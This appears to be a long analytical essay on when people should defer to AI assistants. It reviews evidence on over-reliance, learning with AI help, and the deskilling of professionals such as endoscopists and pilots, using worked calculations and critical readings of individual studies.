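Failing to tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones isn't always a fault. If errors are rare and do little harm, and finding one takes an hour, accepting everything may be the sensible choice. In their review, Raees and Papangelis say that people who do this with a highly accurate system are "merely complying", and so are not relying on it appropriately, which is correct by the definition. But the review also reports that people already weigh effort against stakes to some extent. They overrely less when a right answer is worth the effort, as with an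 email to a boss, than when little depends on it, as in judging the mood of a tweet.

### The 36% break-even

How good must an AI be before access to it helps? Study 1 gives enough figures for a rough answer. People solved 45.8% of the puzzles without AI, 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. If the chatbot is right on a share *q* of the puzzles, average accuracy with it is

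71.0 × *q* + 31.5 × (1 − *q*).

This equals 45.8 when *q* = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5, or about 0.36. So access to the chatbot raised average accuracy as long as the chatbot was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles.

| Chatbot right on | Average accuracy with access | Change from 45.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.4% | −4.4 points |
| 36% | 45.7% | About 0 |
| 50% | 51.3% | +5.5 points |
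| 80% | 63.1% | +17.3 points |
| 95% | 69.0% | +23.2 points |
| 99% | 70.6% | +24.8 points |

The calculation assumes that people consult the chatbot as often as they did in the study, on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and follow it just as readily, so the middle column never exceeds 71%. People would probably consult a better chatbot more often. If that increased its benefits and harms in the same proportion, the break-even would not change. If people also stopped resisting its errors, the break-even would rise. In the extreme case, someone who copies every answer is exactly as accurate as the chatbot, so the break-even is their own unaided accuracy, which here is 45.8%.

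The 36% does not carry over to other work. The same calculation for the people with pay and feedback in Study 3 gives (64.2 − 45.5) / (81.0 − 45.5), or about 53%, because they did better unaided and so had more to lose. Both figures are uncertain. The uncertainty in the unaided scores alone allows a range of about 28% to 45% for Study 1 and about 34% to 71% for this group. Still, a higher figure is what one would expect for people who do better unaided, since a specialist who is right 95% of the time has little to gain from an assistant and much to lose by copying one that is right 90% of the time.

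Subject to those cautions, the result counts against reading the experiments as proof that AI makes people reason worse. The rigged chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet it was still accurate enough to exceed the break-even point. Leading models now err far less often on short puzzles with a single right answer, so the average user gains a lot there even without checking anything.

On a fixed set of questions, complacency cannot cancel the gain from a much more accurate chatbot. People in Study 1 accepted about 80% of the wrong answers they saw. At that rate, they would accept about 400 errors per 1,000 answers from a chatbot that is wrong half the time, and 16 from one that is wrong 2% of the time. Even if they accepted every answer from the second chatbot, they would accept only 20 errors. Because acceptance can rise only from 80% to 100%, any improvement that removes more than about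 a fifth of a model's errors reduces the number people accept.

As assistants improve, though, people bring them more questions, including harder and higher-stakes ones, and the total harm depends on all of these. A low error rate on puzzles is also weak evidence of a model's error rate on a rare disease or a new tax rule. So the better models are a good reason to drop the claim that surrender makes people less accurate on average at tasks like these. They are a weaker reason to stop caring whether anyone is checking, because an average doesn't capture several things.

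### What average accuracy leaves out

When many people use the same model, they can all be wrong at once. This can weaken second opinions, committees and appeals, which depend on people making different mistakes. If nine people vote on yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be wrong on only about one question in 1,100, because five people rarely make a mistake on the same question. If all nine instead copy a model that is wrong 5% of the time, each person is wrong half as often, but the majority is wrong on one question in 20.

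Real people's errors are never fully independent. Most people who get the lily pad puzzle wrong, for example, say 24 days. When intuition misleads nearly everyone in the same direction, a model that makes different errors could even help a group. Shaw and Nave's experiments can't show which effect is larger, because the chatbot's errors were randomized for each participant, so it often answered the same question wrongly for one person and correctly for another. Using several models may help less than it seems. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried the film questions on models from three companies, all three got the same vehicle wrong, though that is only one question.

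An average can also hide the questions that a model handles badly. Suppose a payroll clerk answers 80% of queries correctly, whether routine or unusual. Out of 100 queries, 90 are routine, and an assistant gets 98% of those right. The other 10 concern unusual contracts, and it gets only 30% of those right. If she defers on everything, she gets about 91 right, compared with 80 on her own. If she defers only on the routine queries, she gets about 96. For those extra five, she has to recognise the unusual contracts, and the assistant may sound equally confident on both kinds of query. Her own certainty would probably be little help, judging by the borrowed confidence in Study 3.

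Recognising such a case takes knowledge of the work. Someone who can no longer do a task will struggle to check it, so deferring can, over time, remove the skill that made it safe. Rismanchian and colleagues found a sign of this in college placement tests on a mathematics platform. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the odds that supervised students would solve word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 25% relative to graph problems, which are harder to paste. The researchers did not observe anyone using AI, so the cause is an inference. They also say that calculators and search engines caused no such decline, but they did not test this themselves.

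*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), which is about software teams, calls offloading a rational productivity choice but argues that even intentional surrender gradually erodes a team's understanding, and that nobody notices the loss until the team needs that understanding. The damage is probably limited. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) think that particular skills may decay but that basic cognitive abilities are more resilient, since even deliberate training barely changes them. Some losses also hardly matter. Cardiff University's *Digital technology and cognitive scaffolding* gives the example of phone numbers, which people remembered better in the last century because it was hard to get by otherwise. It uses the term "cognitive reloading" for going back to doing an offloaded task in one's own head. A good way to judge whether a loss matters is to ask whether anyone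 will ever need to reload the task.

For some questions, accuracy isn't defined. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people AI advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. For each dilemma, the researchers had a model write four confident replies, one for each combination of two decisions and two competing values. A family-minded parent could read that turning down a promotion would leave more time with the children, or that accepting it would provide for them. A persuasive case for one option is therefore poor evidence that the option is right, because the model could write an equally fluent case for the other.

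When choosing whom to ask, people most often picked the adviser that used their own values to argue for the decision those values seemed to count against (40% of choices). They apparently wanted help thinking, not just a verdict. They were also warier when the adviser had a larger role. The share who wanted none of the advisers rose from 12% when the adviser would be consulted to 38% when it would act for them. These tasks were imaginary, and people may be less careful when a real agent could save them an hour.

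Finally, somebody has to answer for the result. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI tools that extend people's thinking affect their standing as moral agents. If an assistant is part of how an engineer thinks, its mistake is her mistake, just as a slip of her memory would be, so the extended-mind view excuses her less than it might seem to. When she signs a safety report, other people take the signature to mean that she has examined the design. If she hasn't, she has misled them even if every figure is correct. Surrender is wrong here whatever the model's error rate, unless she states openly that the judgement was the AI's.

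### Sorting tasks into defer, check and do oneself

These considerations suggest an order in which to ask about a task. Accuracy comes second, because for some tasks it isn't the point.

1. **Is it yours to do?** If the answer turns on your own values, if you are doing the task to learn or to stay in practice, or if other people are counting on your personal judgement, do it yourself. The AI can still supply facts.
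2. **Is there evidence that the AI beats you on this kind of question?** Count answers that someone has since verified, and ignore how confident it sounds. If there is no such evidence, don't defer.
3. **What would an unnoticed error cost?** Include the cost of many people making the same one. If the AI has a good record and an error would be cheap and easy to reverse, defer.
4. **Can you check the answer without relying on the same AI?** The original document, a rough estimate or a knowledgeable colleague will do. If you can, check. If you can't, do the task yourself or take it to someone who can.

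An AI's answer is worth checking when the chance of an error, times the chance that the check would catch it, times the harm the error would do, outweighs the effort of checking. Because this takes self-restraint, it works better if people decide in advance which kinds of task to check than if they decide each time, with a finished answer already on the screen.

For example, the owner of a small design firm might receive a supplier's monthly newsletter in Portuguese, which she doesn't read. It is reasonable for her to defer to an AI assistant's translation because she only wants to know whether anything in the newsletter concerns her, the assistant is clearly better at translating than she is, and translation is not a skill she is trying to keep. If the translation mentions a price rise, she would check that sentence with the supplier before changing her budget.

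Next she wants to know how much notice she must give to leave her office. The assistant's answer, based on the lease, is three months. Suppose it is wrong about such clauses 2% of the time, a mistake would cost her $5,000 in extra rent, and reading the clause herself would catch nine errors in ten. Checking would then save her $90 on average (0.02 × 0.9 × $5,000) for about five minutes' work. So she reads the clause herself, because asking the assistant whether it is sure would only consult the same source again.

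Her last job is to choose which of two designers to promote. One brings in more clients and the other trains the juniors. She makes this decision herself, because she can't use a record of past accuracy to determine which contribution the firm should reward, and because both designers will expect her own reasons. She can ask the assistant to list the projects each of them led, but she checks that list against the firm's files, since a missing project could keep someone from being promoted.

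## Finding out what people learn when an AI helps

Someone who does a task in order to learn can learn less with an AI's help, even if every answer it gives is right, and the finished work won't show this. Psychologists distinguish performance, which is how well people do while they practise, from learning, which is what they can still do later and in other conditions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, points out that most large-scale data on AI use cover only performance. Chatbot companies have records of millions of conversations, but these don't show whether the users could have done the task alone afterwards.

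To measure what people learn when an AI helps, researchers test them without AI, let them practise with it, and then test them without it again. A second group takes the same tests but practises without AI. Suppose a firm does this with two groups of trainee bookkeepers.

| Group | Before, without AI | During practice | After, without AI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practises with AI | 40% | 90% | 50% | 10 points |
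| Practises alone | 40% | 55% | 65% | 25 points |

During practice, the group with AI appears to be far ahead. It also beats its own earlier score, so a manager without a second group would conclude that the AI was a good teacher. But comparing the two groups shows that the trainees with AI learned less than half as much as the others. The firm should also assign people to the groups randomly, since the trainees who most want the AI may be weaker or busier than the rest.

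Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 adults on puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. In the middle of three phases, some people could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI place one object correctly. Wu and colleagues then predicted everyone's final unaided speed, in correctly placed objects per minute, from their speed in the middle phase. The prediction was 0.22 too high for people who had asked for help and 0.15 too low for people who hadn't. These errors are modest compared with the groups' average final speeds of 3.4 and 3.9 respectively, but this AI placed only one object at a time. Scores earned with a chatbot that solves the whole problem are likely to be more misleading about what people can do unaided.

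### When the assistant disappears

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, about half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and its solution, so typing "answer?" was enough to get the solution. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone faced the same last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

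| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2, fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3, reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in Experiment 1. To ensure that participants could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the people working alone and only 3% of those with AI, so the comparison group lost many of its weakest members. These exclusions could explain the whole gap between the groups' scores. If everyone excluded would have failed all three final problems, the full groups would have averaged about 54% without AI and 55% with it.

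Experiment 2 solved this with a short pretest that 667 people took before anyone had AI. The researchers excluded similar shares of the two groups, about 12% and 13%. They also gave the comparison group a sidebar with solutions it had already seen, so both groups lost something from their screens before the final problems. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which is the better estimate for fractions. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

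Experiment 3 used reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three alone. Those who had used AI scored 13 points lower on the last three. Five practice questions probably teach people little about reading, so a loss of effort seems more likely than a difference in skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that after getting answers in seconds, people find unaided work slow and tiring by comparison, but they did not test this explanation. In all three experiments, the increase in skipped problems was about half as large as the drop in solved problems, so giving up could explain at most about half of the drop. The rest could come from weaker skill or half-hearted attempts. The final problems came immediately after the AI was removed, and nobody knows whether the effect would have lasted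 until the next day.

### Learning a programming library

A professional who learns a new tool expects to use it again, so the harm from failing to learn is more obvious here. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 mostly junior programmers who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The programmers had 35 minutes to build two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could write the code on request, and the others had no assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

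Those who had used the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. The gap is 17 percentage points, or about a quarter of the hand-coders' score, though Anthropic, the AI company that published the study, describes it as 17% lower. It was largest on debugging, the skill people need most when they check code written by an AI. The hand-coders had run into more errors during the task, many involving the ideas that the quiz covered, and the researchers suspect that they learned by fixing them. Those who used the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

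In their puzzle experiment, Wu and colleagues varied how many points people were charged for help. They randomly assigned people to get no help, help at 0.18 points per request, or help at 0.1 points per request. People charged 0.1 points made about twice as many requests as those charged 0.18 (6.7 compared with 3.3). They also improved least, by 1.32 objects per minute, compared with 1.66 for people charged 0.18 points and 1.95 for people with no help. This is what one would expect if help replaces practice, but the evidence is weak because each group had only about 40 people. At the end, all three groups were about equally accurate, but the people who had been charged 0.1 points took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had received no help.

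### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and about 70% of the students allowed to use it did. All the students then took a test without AI. About a week later, they took another test and wrote another essay, again without AI.

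On the first test, students who could use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. That is 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of the class. A week later, the AI group still scored about 4 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher than the others, who averaged 50%. The evidence for this second gain is weaker, because a gap that large would appear about 7% of the time if AI had no effect. Graders who did not know which students had used AI also rated the AI group's second essays, written without AI, somewhat higher.

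Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students with AI broke the rules of the first test more often, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains about a fifth of their advantage. But no student broke the rules in the second session, so cheating there can't explain the later gain. Although they scored higher, students with AI rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did, which is a reason to test people rather than ask them how much they have learned.

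This is the best single experiment to cite for the view that the alarm about AI and learning is overstated. Contractor and Reyes also combined 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. They note that many studies in this field tested specially designed tutors, so the average is a poor guide to what happens when a student opens an ordinary chatbot. But their own students used an ordinary chatbot and still learned more. So it is wrong to say that using AI while studying generally stops people from learning.

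### Years of practice outside the laboratory

An hour-long experiment can't show how using AI for years affects people. Rismanchian and colleagues found the 25% fall in the odds of solving word problems in placement tests on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. They also examined 3.2 million records of students practising on ALEKS between 2015 and 2025. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems, which are easy to paste into a chatbot, fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, while fifth graders' time hardly changed.

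The 25% fall came from supervised placement tests. In unsupervised tests, the odds of solving word problems rose by 85% relative to graph problems. Weaker students or a changed curriculum should have moved both results in the same direction. Copying from AI explains both, because it would raise scores in unsupervised tests and mean that students had learned less by the time they took supervised ones.

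If 60 of 100 students would once have solved a problem, a 25% fall in odds means about 53 would now. The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 46 to just under 60. The practice records and the test results come from different groups of students, so nobody can check whether the students who skimped on practice did worse later. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

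Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, and instead looked for the pattern that AI-assisted practice would probably leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per solved problem and fewer quick corrections. Most users were not on the rosters of two elite contests that ban AI. Among them, users who showed the pattern more strongly by one standard deviation gained about 18 fewer points in their Codeforces rating, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users on the rosters, there was no clear link.

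In the finals of one of the elite contests, the link seemed to reverse. Among finalists who had started on Codeforces after AI coding tools arrived, those whose practice had shifted further towards the pattern belonged to higher-scoring teams, though this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Yao thinks the contests' qualifying rounds, which also ban AI, keep out people who let AI practise for them but admit those who use it alongside their own practice.

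This fits the experiments, but the pattern is a doubtful measure of AI use. Programmers also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better, and the shift towards the pattern doesn't closely match the release dates of GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Codeforces contests are also unsupervised, so the site's ratings may not measure unaided skill. Even if these measures are sound, a 6% difference is small.

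### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study in this area, measured brain activity rather than learning. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while wearing electrodes, each using a chatbot, a search engine or no tools. Signals from different parts of the brain were most strongly connected in people who used no tools and least in those who used the chatbot. The chatbot users also had trouble quoting their own essays. In a fourth session, 18 people switched, and those who went from the chatbot to no tools still showed weaker connections in some frequency bands.

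Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 people. They point out that Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on pairs of electrodes without clearly explaining how they chose them or allowed for false alarms. The fourth session also reused topics people had already written about, so familiarity could have affected the results. People who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that relying on any tool builds up a "cognitive debt".

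Even a larger study of this kind would provide little evidence about learning. Unsurprisingly, people's brains are less busy when a chatbot is writing for them, and they can't quote sentences they didn't write. The fourth session came closest to testing for lasting effects, but it had the fewest people. In their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and colleagues ask journalists not to use words such as "dumb", "brain rot" or "damage" to describe their findings.

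### Why the results differ

One likely reason is what people ask the AI for. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of people with AI reported using it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems without it. The 27% who mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the comparison group's 77%. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the 12 who relied on the assistant to write or debug their code averaged about 33% on the quiz, while the 12 who sought explanations averaged about 69%. Those who coded by hand averaged 67%, so asking for explanations seems to have prevented a loss in learning without producing a gain.

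Contractor and Reyes found that students who had AI do their writing submitted better essays in the first session, but their advantage was gone a week later. Fewer than ten students used AI this way, while 61% of AI users worked with it mainly as a tutor. So the overall gain comes from a group in which few students had AI do their writing.

In all these comparisons, people chose how to use the AI, and their choice may reflect ability or motivation. In Liu and colleagues' study, another 12% of people with access said that they never used the AI. They solved 89% of the final fraction problems, compared with 77% for the comparison group, which also worked alone. The AI is unlikely to explain this difference, since they didn't use it. They were probably stronger or more motivated to begin with, although the easy pretest hadn't shown it, and the same could be true of people who asked for hints.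 Experiments that assign the kind of help at random provide better evidence. In one such trial, by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 school students, an ordinary chatbot lowered later exam scores, while a version that gave hints did not clearly do so.

The experiments also differ in whether AI replaced practice or added to it. Contractor and Reyes gave everyone the same time and kept early finishers in the room, so students gained little by rushing. Those with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. At home, students can stop as soon as they have an answer, and the ALEKS records suggest that many do. Students in the Middlebury experiment could also win money for correct test answers, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants earned the same whether they learned anything. Shen and Tamkin told their programmers about the quiz but encouraged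 them to work as fast as they could.

What people were learning may also matter. A clear explanation can teach someone what carbon capture is, but learning to add fractions or debug code takes practice. In the logic puzzles, people who spent more of the middle phase working before they asked for help improved more. One extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers at the end, while the number of requests did not predict either. Here too, people chose for themselves when to ask, so the extra work may not have caused the improvement. AI can also give people more practice. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI assessed their attempts, and they improved by almost a standard deviation.

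The length of the follow-up doesn't explain the disagreement so far. The losses for fractions and programming appeared within minutes, and the Middlebury gain was still there after a week, though perhaps smaller. Fan also cites a 120-person experiment by Barcaui, in which people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. So both gains and losses can outlast the session, but nobody has followed the same learners for years and regularly tested them without AI.

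A manager who looks only at average performance may miss an AI tool's opposite effects on different people. In a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues, which Yao summarises, junior patent lawyers who had used an AI drafting tool did no better on average than a comparison group when they later worked without it, but more of them did either well or badly. The tool may have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others.

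### What each design can prove

Fan ranks studies by what the researchers assigned at random. The table follows that order, with a separate row for comparisons between people who chose how to use the AI.

| What the researchers did | Examples | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned the kind of help at random | Bastani and colleagues | Whether one kind of assistant leaves people better at the task than another | Whether people used the help as intended |
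| Assigned access or its price at random | Liu and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; Contractor and Reyes; Wu and colleagues | Whether having AI available changed later unaided performance | Which way of using AI made the difference |
| Compared people who chose different ways of using AI | Answers and hints in Liu and colleagues; delegation and explanations in Shen and Tamkin | Which habits go with better results | Whether the habits or the people made the difference |
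| Searched years of platform records | Rismanchian and colleagues; Yao | Whether learning changed on a large scale in a way that fits the experiments | Who used AI, and whether it caused the change |

A study can support some claims better than others. Liu and colleagues' second experiment is good evidence that access to an AI that supplies answers lowered people's scores a few minutes later. It is much weaker evidence that asking for hints protects people, even though the same people took part. Fan concludes that nobody has yet established whether AI is eroding skill formation across whole populations, because the experiments are small and most of the large datasets lack tests taken without AI.

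### A test for a class or a team

A teacher or manager needs to know whether their own people are learning, and can test this without waiting for that evidence. A fair test uses two skills of similar difficulty, such as two topics in a statistics course or two kinds of contract. Everyone practises one with AI and the other without, so nobody misses out and each person's results on the two skills can be compared.

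1. **Write two short tests for each skill.** Use new problems in the second test. To cancel out differences in difficulty, give half the group version A first and the other half version B.
2. **Test everyone without AI before they practise.** Supervise the test, and tell people that the results won't affect their grades or appraisals.
3. **Divide the group by drawing names.** One half practises the first skill with AI and the second without. The other half does the reverse. Allow the same time for each skill, and ask people to save their conversations with the AI.
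4. **Test both skills again without AI at least a week later.** Ignore how good the work looked during practice.
5. **Compare the gains.** For each person, subtract the gain on the skill practised without AI from the gain on the skill practised with it, then average the results.

Suppose 24 students take ten-question tests and gain an average of 2.8 questions with AI and 4.3 without it, a difference of −1.5. If the differences for individual students have a standard deviation of 3, the margin of error is about 1.2 questions (2 × 3 ÷ √24), so the loss is probably real. For a team of six, the margin would be at least twice as large, and only a very large effect would be detectable. A small team can repeat the test with other skills and pool the results, but one inconclusive round doesn't prove that the AI does no harm.

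If students gain clearly less with AI, the teacher can check the saved conversations to see whether they mostly asked for answers or for explanations. The teacher can then change what students may ask for on the next two topics and repeat the test.

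## Keeping the skills of experienced workers 

Experienced workers have skills that learners may never acquire, but they can lose those skills through lack of practice. To measure this deskilling, researchers have to test how well people work without AI before they start using it and again months or years later. Few have done so, although the argument that automation causes deskilling is more than 40 years old.

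### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants where computers had taken over from human operators. Engineers may see operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. That leaves operators with the tasks the engineers couldn't automate, mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

1. **The machine takes the routine cases.** The operators stop practising them.
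2. **Their skill fades.** A practised operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. The same person out of practice overshoots and corrects, and can't tell whether the plant is faulty or the last adjustment was wrong.
3. **Their knowledge fades too.** People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.
4. **The machine fails.** Something unusual has probably gone wrong, so the operator now needs more skill than an ordinary day used to demand.

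Operators who run a plant by hand also keep a picture of its current state in their heads. Some arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A person who suddenly takes over from a machine doesn't have it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. The problem can stay hidden for years while people who once ran the plant by hand still work there.

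*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to people who supervise AI agents. An engineer might approve an agent's code for months and then have to repair a fault that the agent can't. But she may have hours to do it, with documentation and colleagues to help, while a plant operator may have only minutes. The argument also doesn't predict how much skill people will lose or how fast. The most direct evidence on both comes from medicine.

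### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021. The system marks suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a trial, the system was on some days and off on others. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

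| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Found at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a sizeable fall.

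A before-and-after comparison can't show that AI caused the decline, because other things changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier schedule may have tired or rushed the doctors. But if they were doing fewer screening examinations, their total workload may have risen much less than the number of diagnostic examinations did.

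A more serious worry is that the mix of patients may have changed. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. Detection with the AI on was also lower than before the AI arrived, even though the tool has usually raised detection in trials. That difference could be chance, but a change in patients would explain it at least as well as a loss of skill.

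Detection fell more at the two centres that had started with the highest rates (by 8.4 and 12.1 points) than at the others (by about 1 and 4 points). Part of a high starting rate is usually luck, so the rates at those two centres would probably have fallen somewhat anyway.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests their habits may have changed instead. Perhaps they searched less carefully because they had got used to the AI's markings. Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long the doctors spent looking, so they couldn't test this. Patients would be no better off if the cause were habit, but a habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

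In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may practise "skill reallocation", giving less attention to spotting growths and more to exposing the whole bowel and judging what they find. This is possible, but nobody measured whether the Polish doctors got better at those tasks. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for controlled trials.

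### Two studies that found no decline

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of the six got worse and three got better.

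This is reassuring, but the study was too small to rule out a meaningful loss. Given the margin of error, the experienced doctors' final rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 31%. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The researchers also counted only larger growths, so both studies could be right if doctors had become worse only at spotting small ones.

Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the harm may be temporary. They tested doctors after removing the AI for good, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Japanese study *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) counts against this. It followed a hospital for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and unaided detection did not decline. However, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which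 could hide a loss of skill. An editorial on the study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also notes that the team included developers of the AI system.

The October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* rates the loss of unaided skill as an early signal rather than a demonstrated effect, and counts only the Polish study as direct evidence. Including the other two studies weakens the signal.

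Even if the loss of skill is real, it might not matter much, because patients benefit from what the doctor and the AI find together. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals, in which AI raised detection for doctors of all skill levels. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 points. If AI raises detection by 8.1 points when it is on, and having used it lowers detection by 6 points when it is off, patients gain overall as long as it is on for more than about 43% of examinations (6 ÷ 14.1).

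That threshold may be too low. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have been searching less carefully. If this accounted for 6 of the 8.1 points, the real gain would be 2.1 points and the threshold would be about 74%. A clinic whose AI is nearly always on could still see a net benefit, but one that has it on alternate days might not.

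### Engineers, accountants and surveys

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), an article in *Nature*, gathers evidence from other professions. For software engineers, it relies on Shen and Tamkin's trial, which quizzed them on a library that was new to them. The trial therefore shows that engineers with AI learned less, not that they lost a skill. To show deskilling, researchers would need to test engineers on something they could already do, such as finding faults in familiar code, before and after months of using AI.

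Her example from accounting is closer to deskilling. In 2018, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues reported on accountants who lost access to an automated system after using it for more than a decade. The accountants found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system didn't use AI, but they had gone without practice for far longer than anyone in the colonoscopy studies.

Lenharo also cites a survey of US health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through overreliance on AI. Workers can worry about a loss that hasn't happened or fail to notice one that has, so the survey doesn't show whether their skills have declined.

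In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers for examples of how they used AI at work. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, and people who were more confident in themselves reported more. But people who put in less effort haven't necessarily lost any ability. Someone who corrects a machine translation works less hard than someone who translates from scratch, but may still be able to translate without the machine.

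In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Gerlich surveyed 666 people and found that heavier users of AI tools scored lower on critical thinking. A one-time survey can't show whether AI weakened their thinking or people who already disliked hard thinking used AI more. Surveys are more useful for finding out which tasks people have stopped doing themselves, since the skills those tasks require are the ones to test first.

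### What airlines tried

Airlines have dealt with this problem for decades because autopilots do most of the flying. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Their manual control of the aircraft was mostly intact, even though only two of them ever practised with all the automation off.

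The pilots did worse at the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position and noticing failed instruments. When they navigated without the flight computer, they missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. None had kept up this kind of navigation. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they couldn't measure a decline directly. But the results match a 1971 experiment in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept their hand control but forgot much of the procedures.

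Manual skills may also erode somewhat without practice. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand, and accuracy differed between groups with different amounts of practice. The study compared different pilots rather than following the same pilots over time, so practice may not be the only reason for the difference.

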